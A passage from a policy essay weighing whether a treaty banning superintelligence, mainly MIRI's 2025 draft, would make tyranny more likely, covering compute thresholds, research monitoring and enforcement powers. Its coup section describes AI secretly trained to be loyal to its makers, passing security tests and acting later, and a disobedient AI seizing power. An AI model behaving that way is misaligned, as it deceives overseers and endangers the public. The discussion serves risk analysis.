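These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI gives the threefold rate a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 times, which would put the time from sixteen chips to one between eight months and nearly seven years. It also reports one researcher's own guess, which has an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times and which he says might change from day to day. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so researchers have few models to work with. The sixfold estimate depends heavily on twelve models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

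The catch-up estimates are even noisier, with rates for individual capability levels ranging from about 2× to 30,000× per year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* saw this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, though he agreed that 3× per year was too low for catch-up.

The catch-up rates of 16 or 60 times probably also overstate how fast a forbidden capability would come within reach. They measure how quickly small developers reproduce what a large one has already done, often by training on the large model's output. Under a ban, people could keep catching up with the models that existed when it began, but they would have no stronger model to copy if they wanted to go further. If today's best models turned out to be dangerous enough already, the higher rates would apply.

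The most serious technical objection is that small machines may benefit less from progress than large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much extra compute each model then needed. At small scales they could account for a gain of less than 100 times between 2012 and 2023, whereas the earlier study had estimated 22,000 times. Most of the difference seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A gain of 100 times in eleven years is only about 1.5 times a year. At that pace, it would take more than six years before one chip could do work that now takes sixteen.

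However, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used at most about 10^18 FLOP. By the same arithmetic as before, sixteen H100s running for a year perform roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so a group of chips just under the treaty's limit is small only by the standards of a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI calculates that the results imply a rate of 2.2 times a year at around 10^23 FLOP, which gives three and a half years instead of six. This calculation extrapolates the measurements across five orders of magnitude and leaves out most gains from better data and later stages of training.

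Not all researchers have adopted the higher estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, still uses estimates between about 2.5 and 3.2 times a year, including the one from image recognition that Matthew Barnett used. It seems reasonable to expect that work needing sixteen chips today will need only one in one to four years, though there is a good chance that this is too short or too long. Even four years is short for a treaty that might have to last for decades.

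A rule that covered every H100 would mostly affect companies, universities and a few wealthy hobbyists, since a single chip cost roughly $30,000 at 2025 prices. But as computing gets cheaper, many more people could afford hardware with the same capability. Progress may also be uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another invention of that size would let about two chips do the work of sixteen, perhaps with no warning.

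Enforcers would not know how low the limit had to be, so Peter Barnett recommends acting early and conservatively. That is sensible if the danger is extinction, but it also means that officials would tighten the rules before they had evidence that they needed to, which would suit the would-be tyrant Thiel describes.

### Watching researchers instead of machines

MIRI proposes restricting AI research so that the chip limit doesn't have to shrink. If nobody improves the algorithms, sixteen chips will be no more dangerous later than they are now. Scher and colleagues accept that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if current trends continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". This is their main reason for restricting research, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

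Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to hold AI back for more than a few months. So the plan protects the owners of ordinary computers by tracking and interviewing researchers instead, and it must start long before those computers are dangerous.

Monitoring researchers instead of the owners of powerful computers would put far fewer people under surveillance. Scher and colleagues estimate that inspectors would have to watch tens of thousands of researchers at most. The owners of computers with a capable graphics chip probably number in the hundreds of millions. A police force large enough to interview every researcher would still be much too small to run a police state.

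Policing research would require deeper surveillance of each person than monitoring chips does. In principle, a monitor on a chip can be limited to checking whether the chip is training a forbidden model. To find out whether a mathematician is working on a forbidden idea, somebody has to ask her, question her colleagues, or read what she writes. Scher and colleagues want these methods to be non-invasive, and interviews might be enough for researchers who cooperate, but the people most likely to break the rules will not cooperate. Inspectors trying to catch them would soon want access to private messages. Researchers, unlike data centres, can also move to a country that refuses to take part.

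The number of people under watch may also be too low. Epoch AI thinks that much of algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as carefully filtered text and examples written by another AI model. Companies spend billions of dollars on this data, and one supplier, Surge AI, has passed $1 billion in revenue. If its work counts as dangerous research, the treaty has to cover many people who would not call themselves AI researchers. If it does not, the treaty has to keep lowering its limit on chips. A ban lasting several decades would also have to decide who may learn the relevant skills as well as who may use them, so students would add to the total every year.

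On the other hand, the scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues describe may make research easier to control. If the benefits of the most valuable discoveries appear only in large training runs, a researcher with a gaming computer cannot tell which of her ideas matter. Monitoring data centres would then slow down research without anyone reading her private notes. This is the most hopeful possibility for people who want both a ban and free inquiry, but the evidence for it is still thin.

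Policing AI would become more intrusive if AI systems could do AI research themselves. Peter Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would then be far less effective. Inspectors would have to know what people were asking existing models to do, which is much closer to reading everyone's conversations than to checking whether a data centre is training a new model.

The same would be true if somebody trained a dangerous model before the ban or in spite of it. Training may take thousands of chips, but Peter Barnett notes that the finished model can run on a few, and that the largest openly available models, at about a terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive. States have no way to prove to one another that they have deleted every copy. Enforcement would then have to extend to small machines almost at once, rather than tightening gradually as in the table, because using a model would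 now be the dangerous act. A ban could be much less intrusive if it came early enough to prevent such models, which is its advocates' best argument for hurrying.

### A shorter ban, fewer chips, or giving up

A time-limited pause would avoid most of the problem if it really ended. If a dangerous system needed 10,000 chips at the start and research cut that number threefold each year, the system would still need more than sixteen chips when a five-year pause ended, whereas a tenfold yearly cut would bring it below sixteen within three years. Over twenty years, even the threefold rate would reduce the number of chips needed by a factor of about 3.5 billion. That extrapolation isn't a credible forecast, but it shows why a ban of that length depends on controlling research.

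Matthew Barnett doubts that a temporary pause would stay temporary. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to a treaty that still stands. He expects governments to keep extending an AI pause because nobody can prove that a new system is safe. They might also fear that ending the pause would cause a sudden jump in capability, as developers could then use all the hardware and ideas that had built up during it.

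His own examples are mixed, however. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, and the 2014 American moratorium on experiments that make viruses more dangerous also ended. But the people who most want an AI pause want a long one. Scher and colleagues say that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

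Controlling chip production is the least intrusive reply because the burden falls on a few factories. Peter Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be considerably easier than finding those already sold, and notes that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. He also suggests selling small customers access to computers in large data centres instead of the chips themselves. Controlling production answers much of the 2023 argument. Matthew Barnett and Belrose both assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper during a ban, but the factories that make it cheaper are among the easiest things to inspect.

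Fewer chips would probably slow algorithmic progress as well. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if the price of computing had stayed constant, most of the new ideas of recent years would never have appeared, because researchers find them by trial and error and each trial costs money. Another participant thought that hardware restrictions would still eventually be insufficient. Both seem right, since controls on factories could delay progress by years but would not affect the chips already in circulation.

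Peter Barnett expects that better methods of distributed training, in which many separate groups of chips train one model over the internet, would force governments either to lower the limit or to look for suspicious traffic. He suggests that internet providers could look for it. Enforcement that began with counting chips would then include monitoring communications, even if nobody had discovered a better algorithm.

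States might abandon a ban before they accepted anything like a police state. This is quite likely in democracies, where voters would notice inspectors in their homes, and Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement might not last as long as necessary. If so, increasingly intrusive policing is more likely to end in a failed treaty than in tyranny. But advocates of a ban cannot rely on this defense for long, because a ban that ends when it becomes intrusive will not prevent superintelligence after that.

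The choice would come gradually. If the limit fell threefold each year, it would go from sixteen chips to about five, then two, then less than one. Each change would look like a technical adjustment to an accepted rule, and the officials proposing it could truthfully say that the old limit no longer worked. Governments that already watch their citizens closely would find each step easy to carry out and might welcome it. The countries most likely to maintain a strict ban would therefore be those where it did the most harm to liberty.

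## Is tyranny more likely with a treaty or without one?

Defenders of an AI treaty mostly accept that officials could abuse its powers. Their main reply is that critics should compare the treaty with the world that will exist if AI development continues, rather than with today's world, in which nobody has superintelligence. A future of continued development might be less free than one with treaty inspectors. The logic is sound, because a risk counts against a treaty only if the treaty increases it, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI treaty would increase the risk of tyranny.

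### How power could concentrate without a treaty

Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present path, a private company will build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps in partnership with government agencies. If the system did what its makers wanted, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world. It might give them an economic and military lead that nobody could challenge, and few mechanisms exist to stop their rule from becoming permanent. A treaty would prevent this by keeping the technology from everyone, including governments.

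Scher and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the figure of one to ten people, but it is an understandable guess. Harvard's Ash Center (2024) published an essay saying that the choice to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches humans across cognitive tasks, rests with "a few people at very few companies". But company executives answer to courts, investors, employees and a government with an army, and they would have to overcome all of these to rule with AGI rather than just build it.

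*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from many people, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, special forces commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed him personally, and those systems would carry out an unlawful order unless somebody had designed them to refuse.

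The plotters could also come from an AI company. Its leaders might train a system to be secretly loyal to them. The system might pass every security test and act on that loyalty only after an army had given it control of weapons. Or a few executives or officials might use the best models to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons before anyone else had access to comparable ones.

So far this is a forecast. No government has replaced its army with machines, and one that tried would need years of visible spending, which a legislature could refuse. Davidson and colleagues also recommend safeguards that don't require a treaty, such as auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, sharing the best systems among several parties, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. Defenders of a treaty respond that companies and governments in a race will be tempted to skip these safeguards, which seems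 plausible judging by the incentives alone.

An AI-enabled coup in one country would produce a national dictatorship. It would lead to authoritarian global governance only if the AI gave its owners enough of an advantage to overpower every other country. Superintelligence might give them that advantage, but a model slightly better than its competitors would not. Defenders of a treaty therefore have to explain how a national dictatorship would become a global one, just as critics have to explain how control over chips would turn into control over everything else.

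MIRI's version of the argument is also in tension with its other views. It expects the makers of superintelligence to lose control of it, in which case the one to ten people would die with everyone else rather than rule them. The warning about tyranny should therefore most worry readers who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI. But the two dangers are linked. A commenter discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power and cannot easily have humans oversee it. A disobedient system could then take over for itself.

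Power might become concentrated without a coup. Carvalho (2025), at the University of Oxford, warns of an unlikely but very bad outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He also thinks AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom, and he doesn't estimate which outcome is more likely.

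### Two ways to lose a free society

A state can endanger liberty by being too weak as well as too strong. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services, and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Outside the corridor, the state is either a "despotic Leviathan", which suppresses society, or an "absent Leviathan", which cannot protect anyone. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 as examples of the despotic Leviathan, and the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example of the absent one.

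Governments can only regulate what they can measure, and Bullock and colleagues think AGI would let them measure far more. A state could analyse huge amounts of data in real time and predict what individuals would do. But AGI could also strengthen companies, criminals and private groups until the state could no longer govern them. *AI and Leviathan Part III*, a Foundation for American Innovation essay, predicts that slow governments will break up or retreat to a few core tasks. In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock warns that a government that adopts AI too slowly will be outmanoeuvred by bad actors, while adopting it too fast, with too few safeguards, invites surveillance.

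The corridor is narrow partly because new technology keeps changing the balance of power between the state and its citizens. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory employment helped democracy, because large workforces could organise mass protests that were hard to suppress. If machines did most of the work, strikes would threaten rulers much less. Citizens would lose power because the government no longer needed them, as they would if it had loyal AI soldiers.

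Bullock and colleagues write about AGI in general, but their framework suggests a treaty would have mixed effects. By preventing AGI, it would keep a powerful tool from both the state and its rivals. The state would also learn where the large groups of chips are and what researchers are working on. That knowledge may do little harm in a country with strong courts and a free press but a lot in one already close to despotism, so a single worldwide probability of tyranny hides the difference between countries.

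Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that people who predict permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutions that have brought liberal societies through similar predicted crises. If Goldstein and Salib are right, both sides exaggerate the risk of tyranny, because a healthy democracy could probably survive both AI companies and treaty inspectors. But in those earlier crises rulers needed people to work and fight for them, and AI could end that need.

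Amodei has gone further, hoping that AGI could give democracies a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991". *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) objects that his 2024 essay discusses democracy's fragility at length and then treats democracy as permanent once the right technology is in place. Another problem is that the advantage would be good only as long as the countries holding it stayed democratic, and an AI-enabled coup in the leading one would hand it to a dictator.

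### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom's earlier work gives reasons for stronger global controls, but his latest is much cooler towards a long ban. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure ageing. Suppose people now alive have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if it went well. Let *x* be the probability that it kills everyone at once. Launching it raises their life expectancy if

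(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting can still make sense if research makes AI safer in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is a little over nine years. If it starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about eight months. On these assumptions, a ban lasting several decades is hard to justify.

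Bostrom's calculation assumes that someone could choose the launch date. He acknowledges that nobody can, and lists ways a real pause might backfire. One is that enforcers build a strong control apparatus and "the future shifts in a more totalitarian direction". An exemption for national security might also move AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a greater risk of an AI-assisted coup. Governments might cheat in secret or start a conflict by accusing each other of cheating. He gives no probabilities for any of these.

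The danger depends on who pauses. If a leading company used its lead for extra safety work, no enforcement would be needed, and the pause would end when a competitor caught up. A moratorium by one government would increase the risk of militarisation and of a self-coup, in which leaders already in office seize powers they have no right to. Bostrom thinks an international ban might avoid some of that risk if it covered all new frontier systems and had effective verification. But such a ban would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country, and its enforcement might eventually lead to global totalitarianism. Looser enforcement would leave AI to secret programmes and the least cooperative states.

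This partly supports both sides. Critics of a treaty can cite the warning about totalitarianism, and defenders can cite the point about self-coups, although that point specifically supports a treaty without military exemptions.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, which leaves out most victims of a tyranny that lasted for centuries. His formulas include death rates and quality of life but nothing specific to political freedom. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the timing from the standpoint of existential risk too, but set this aside for future work that "might never get done". His numbers are therefore not enough to decide whether a treaty's risk of tyranny is worth taking, and he says they do not imply any particular policy.

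### A simple test

If everything else is equal, a treaty is better than no treaty when

(fall in probability of catastrophe × its badness) > (rise in probability of lasting tyranny × its badness).

Catastrophe here means something like human extinction. Both changes compare a world with the treaty to one without it. Critics think the treaty would make tyranny more likely, while defenders such as Scher and colleagues think it would make tyranny less likely. If the defenders are right, the right-hand side is negative, and any treaty that doesn't make catastrophe more likely passes the test, however bad tyranny is.

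The numbers in this table are invented, to show how each side could reach its conclusion.

| | Defender's case | Critic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe without a treaty | 10% | 3% |
| Catastrophe with a treaty | 4% | 2% |
| Lasting tyranny without a treaty | 8% | 2% |
| Lasting tyranny with a treaty | 5% | 5% |
| Badness of catastrophe | 100 | 100 |
| Badness of lasting tyranny | 80 | 80 |
| Left-hand side | 6% × 100 = 6 | 1% × 100 = 1 |
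| Right-hand side | −3% × 80 = −2.4 | 3% × 80 = 2.4 |
| Is the treaty better? | Yes | No |

A higher risk of tyranny is not enough to justify the critic's rejection of the treaty. If she kept her own figures for tyranny but accepted the defender's figures for catastrophe, the treaty's reduction in the risk of catastrophe would exceed its increase in the risk of tyranny by 6 to 2.4. To reject it, she would have to think lasting tyranny more than twice as bad as catastrophe. Some people might think so, if the regime were cruel enough and never ended, but most critics seem to rely on catastrophe being unlikely or on a treaty failing to prevent it.

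Defenders of a treaty have some reason to think it would add little risk of tyranny. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies points out that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. The nuclear comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because the main nuclear powers kept their weapons, so those treaties never had to force the strongest states to give up the technology altogether.

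Whether the second change is positive or negative depends heavily on whether superintelligence would obey its makers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a treaty there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds it. If it disobeys, the result is catastrophe, and if it obeys, there is a 20 percent chance that its controllers set up a lasting tyranny. A treaty would prevent all of this but carry its own 2 percent risk of tyranny.

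Someone who thinks there is a 2 percent chance that AI will be obedient faces a 49 percent risk of catastrophe and a 0.2 percent risk of tyranny without the treaty. On those estimates, the treaty makes tyranny ten times as likely but is still obviously worth it. Someone who puts the chance of obedience at 90 percent faces a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a 9 percent risk of tyranny without the treaty, and the treaty reduces both. The people most afraid of losing control of AI should probably concede that a treaty might make tyranny more likely, partly because more people would survive to live under it.

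Surveys of experts help with only part of the test. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They also quote individual guesses, including 20 percent from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. These figures describe the danger from AI, but none of them estimates how much a treaty would help. In the same survey, nearly three quarters of respondents thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern. That question didn't ask how likely this was, and it didn't mention treaty enforcement. Caplan's 5 percent is not specific to treaties either.

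Subtracting one guess from another makes the uncertainty worse. If the critic's 2 and 5 percent could each be wrong by a factor of three, the true values might be anywhere from 0.7 to 6 percent and from 1.7 to 15 percent. Those ranges overlap, so she could not be sure that a treaty raised the risk. The ranges for the defender's 8 and 5 percent would also overlap, so the defender could not be sure that a treaty lowered it.

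### What a treaty might only postpone

Even if a treaty kept superintelligence away from a small group for decades, somebody might build it afterwards. Scher and colleagues say the conditions for ending the ban may include a globally monitored AI development project. Whoever ran that project would control the technology that worries them today, possibly with no competitor. Joint control by many states would be better than control by ten executives, but it would have to hold even when one member saw a chance to take over.

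Suppose building superintelligence carries an 8 percent risk of tyranny no matter when it is built, and enforcing a ban first adds 2 percent. The treaty then raises the total risk to almost 10 percent. To bring the total below 8 percent, the delay would have to cut the later risk to about 6 percent or less. Scher and colleagues hope that governments would use the time to build the institutions they need, and they suggest that leaders could make progress on power concentration a condition for lifting the ban. But governments that had just gained new powers over AI might be slow to limit them. Bostrom also worries that an international body with broad discretion could keep extending the ban.

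A treaty might also leave existing AI surveillance untouched. The MIRI draft preserves access to current AI and allows for specialised applications. Police could keep using today's models to recognise faces and sort through messages, and facial recognition already seems to help governments suppress protest. The ban would probably stop such tools from improving to the point where a ruler no longer needed police officers, which is a benefit if Davidson and colleagues are right about coups. It would do much less for people whose government can already control them with its existing officers and software.

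## What draft AI treaties would allow, and what governments say

Whether a treaty would make tyranny more likely depends a great deal on the powers it gave its enforcers. Several advocates have written down what those powers might be. The most detailed text is the MIRI draft of November 2025, which has fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It is good evidence of how much power people who want a ban think they would need, but much weaker evidence of what governments would sign. Scher and colleagues describe many of their own numbers as guesses.

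The draft creates two main institutions. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, sets policy and the budget. Under it, the Coalition Technical Body keeps track of chips, coordinates inspections and proposes changes to the technical limits. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them at any time.

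| Power | Who is watched | Who decides | Who can appeal | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve | The developer's government, to the Council | No date |
| Control of chips | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents; chip makers and sellers | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes | The owner's government, to the Council | When officials certify that a chip has been destroyed |
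| Limits on research | People working on restricted or neighbouring topics | The technical body, unless the US or China vetoes | Researchers can ask for a new ruling on a topic; governments can go to the Council | No date |
| Challenge inspections | Suspected sites | The Council, by consensus | Nobody, but a state can reject particular inspectors | When the inspection is over |
| Protective Actions, including force | Any state, company or group | Any member state, on its own | A member state, to the Council afterwards | When the coalition certifies that the activity has stopped, the target gives up its chips, or the attacker decides the threat has passed |

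### Permission to train

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. People could keep using existing models, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to train any one of them further. The ceiling is deliberately below the frontier, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

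To get permission, a developer must submit its code and let officials see its training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must then approve the run in writing. Inspectors may not take data away, and the site must log who sees it, but the technical body has to share information about the run with the American and Chinese governments. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized translation model would need the consent of two foreign governments, and both would learn a good deal about its work. Article IV sets no deadline for their decision and doesn't limit their reasons for refusing.

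A definition in Article II presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Enforcers therefore don't have to prove intent, which would often be impossible. But a company that exceeded the limits with a harmless model would be in the same legal position as one that was trying to build superintelligence. Article XII then allows necessary and proportionate force against activities aimed at building superintelligence.

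### Control over chips

Under Article V, owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep their chips in monitored sites, though they could often still use them remotely. They would need to give two weeks' notice and get the technical body's agreement before moving any.

Article VII lists possible forms of monitoring, including on-site inspectors, cameras, and devices that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. The Council could use such a switch if it could not verify compliance, which is a much lower bar than proving a violation. If a country's banks and ministries relied on AI, this would give two governments leverage over it on matters unrelated to superintelligence. The draft permits remote switches but does not require them, and a treaty could do without them if inspectors were always present.

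The trade controls cover more than AI chips. Members could not normally sell AI chips to states outside the agreement, and they would need the technical body's authorisation to sell those states any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Many ordinary products, including phones, contain such chips. Scher and colleagues present access to AI chips as a reason to join, and for most countries it would be a strong one. But a state that stayed out because it feared the Council's power would depend on the Council's technical body for much of its electronics.

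A treaty also has to deal with chips that companies have already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that wherever somebody has enough capacity to violate an agreement, that capacity must be under control. They use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a given policy stops working. The appendix to the MIRI draft gives a rough idea of where some of those points are:

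| Size of group, in H100-equivalents | Target for finding them all | How authorities might find them |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, mandatory reports |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with builders and technicians, inspections |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | The same, plus payments to owners who hand over chips |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | Sting operations, surveillance of the black market, informants |

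Foreign governments can do much of the detection by satellite for clusters of more than about 10,000 chips, but finding those with fewer than about 100 is mostly a job for the police. Scher and colleagues would leave sting operations to each country's own authorities, because foreign agents running them would violate its sovereignty. They also suggest building location tracking into the security updates for chips, so that owners could not install the updates without the tracking. None of these methods is unusual in a criminal investigation. But the articles contain nothing about warrants or judges, so an owner's protection would depend entirely on where she lived.

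Article V gives every state 120 days to find and move all its covered chips, but the appendix estimates that the smallest groups will take two years. If that estimate is right, nearly every member would start out in breach of the treaty, and the Council could choose whom to accuse. A real treaty could easily fix this with a longer deadline.

### Researchers and informants

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research: better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for training it outside monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify each restricted project as "controlled", which could continue under monitoring, or "banned", which nobody could fund, publish or teach. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal unless it made AI more capable in general.

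Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish those who broke the rules. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on related ones, and the researcher's own government could sit in. They could also track these people's employment and place auditors in some organisations. The draft sets no time limit on "previously worked", so scientists could still be subject to interviews decades after leaving the field.

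The draft doesn't define what counts as a neighbouring area, so it is hard to say how many people this would cover. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, and perhaps only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions more have some technical knowledge of AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways of checking whether researchers comply, but leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. That is probably the most important gap for anyone worried about tyranny, because officials who can redraw the boundary of forbidden research can also decide whom to watch.

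The draft lets each state choose its own punishments, as long as they are proportionate and severe enough to deter. The commentary mentions fines and prison under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A footnote suggests that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The commentary also cites the American doctrine that some nuclear information is "born secret", even when a private citizen works it out alone. Courts have not settled whether this doctrine violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a publication that planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb worked.

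Informants would get far better protection than suspects. Under Article X, a state may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison anyone who reports a violation in good faith, and other members must offer asylum to informants and their families. Secrecy clauses in employment contracts would not bind informants. These protections could help expose a government that was cheating. But a researcher whose own government falsely accused her of banned work would have no right under the treaty to a hearing, a lawyer or an international complaint, and the asylum rule would cover her only if she had reported someone else.

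### A council of two

The November draft revises *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The older text creates a central agency that closely resembles other UN-style bodies. The revision moves most of the inspecting and nearly all the authority to the United States and China.

| Question | Older draft | November 2025 draft |
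|---|---|---|
| Who governs? | A conference where each state has one vote, and a council of 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | A council that starts with the United States and China, and can add others |
| Who approves a challenge inspection? | A majority of the council | Every council member |
| What happens if officials don't answer a request to train? | The developer can go ahead after 30 days, unless the agency extends the period | The developer must keep waiting |
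| Who sees information about declared training runs? | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Who can amend the treaty? | All members, with none voting against | The council |
| When does it end? | No date | No date |

The change makes a world government less likely, because the centre would have little staff, money or intelligence of its own. But it makes a cartel more likely, because two governments could rewrite the treaty for everyone else. The other parties' only formal role would be to make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not be a party. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement, as it already does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

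The consensus rule also protects the two leading powers, the United States and China, from enforcement. A challenge inspection gives a state only 24 hours to open a suspected site, and each member could face up to 20 a year. But because every Council member must approve an inspection, either country could veto one on its own territory. Apparently either could also block a finding that it had broken the rules. Every other state would have to accept whatever the two agreed.

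Scher and colleagues defend the small Council partly because a few members can react faster than many. They are right about speed, and the rivalry between the two countries is also a check, since neither could use the Council against a third country without the other's consent. That check would fail when their interests coincided. Both might want to keep India from making its own AI chips, for example, and Article VI would let them block the sale of the necessary machines and cap the number of chips the world produced.

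In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the number of chips permitted or the boundaries of research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This time limit is sensible, but Article III does not stop the Director-General from issuing the same order again as soon as it lapses.

### Disputes and the use of force

Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a government that suspects a violation can ask the other side to explain itself. The other side has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council judges the case and can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Because the Council also makes the rules, it is despotic by Kant's test. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for Article XI, encourages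 states to take some disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft has no court.

Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone who is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. They range from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. A state doesn't need the Council's approval first. It needs "credible evidence", which the draft doesn't define, and outside emergencies it should try measures such as sanctions before using force. It must also:

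- use no more force than is necessary, and limit harm to civilians where practical;
- publish a statement of what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop;
- not use the attack as a pretext for changing a government, taking territory or seizing resources;
- stop once the threat is over.

The Council reviews each action afterwards. These limits are stricter than any that governed the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and a published statement would make it easier to see when an attack had gone beyond its purpose. But an attacker with a seat on the Council could probably veto criticism of itself. The article also forbids permanent occupation but has no rule on temporary occupation.

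Scher and colleagues argue that states will defend themselves against superintelligence whatever a treaty says, so it is better to write the rules down, and that open threats deter violators. MIRI also points out that inspections and a disputes procedure give frightened governments an alternative to war. But the draft treaty's article gives states a legal excuse to use weapons they already have. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. States that joined would accept a wider reading and promise not to retaliate against measured strikes, but states that never joined could be bombed under the same rule without having agreed to it.

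The promise not to retaliate is also the part states are least likely to keep in a crisis. It might hold if the target were a company in a small country, but a nuclear power whose data centre had just been blown up would probably ignore Article XII. In practice, the article would mostly authorise force by strong states against weak ones.

### Leaving the treaty and ending the ban

The agreement has no end date. A state may leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during that year it must remove or disable all its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. After it leaves, other countries may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence.

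Arms control treaties are usually easier to leave than the MIRI draft. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) calls the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union perhaps the closest parallel. START ran for fifteen years, with the option of a five-year extension, and either side could withdraw with six months' notice without disarming first. The MIRI draft is stricter because even one violation might be fatal. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and sanctions did not stop it.

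Scher and colleagues discuss what would justify lifting the ban, such as years of success in making AI systems safe, but the treaty's articles include none of those conditions. Ending the ban would take an amendment, which either the United States or China could block. The drafters regard this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term political pressure. But either country could also keep the ban in place after a well-founded scientific consensus that the danger had passed. If the treaty instead had a fixed term, both governments would have to agree to renew it, though the ban might then lapse during an unrelated quarrel.

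The articles contain safeguards against careless use of force, leaks of commercial secrets and retaliation against informants, but very little to stop a member government from using its treaty duties to persecute its own people. When the MIRI Technical Governance Team released the draft, it said it planned to examine the threat of authoritarianism in a later post. The team has since used its blog to answer objections about secret projects and countries that refuse to join, but in late November 2026 the blog listed no post with "authoritarianism" in its title.

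### Other proposals

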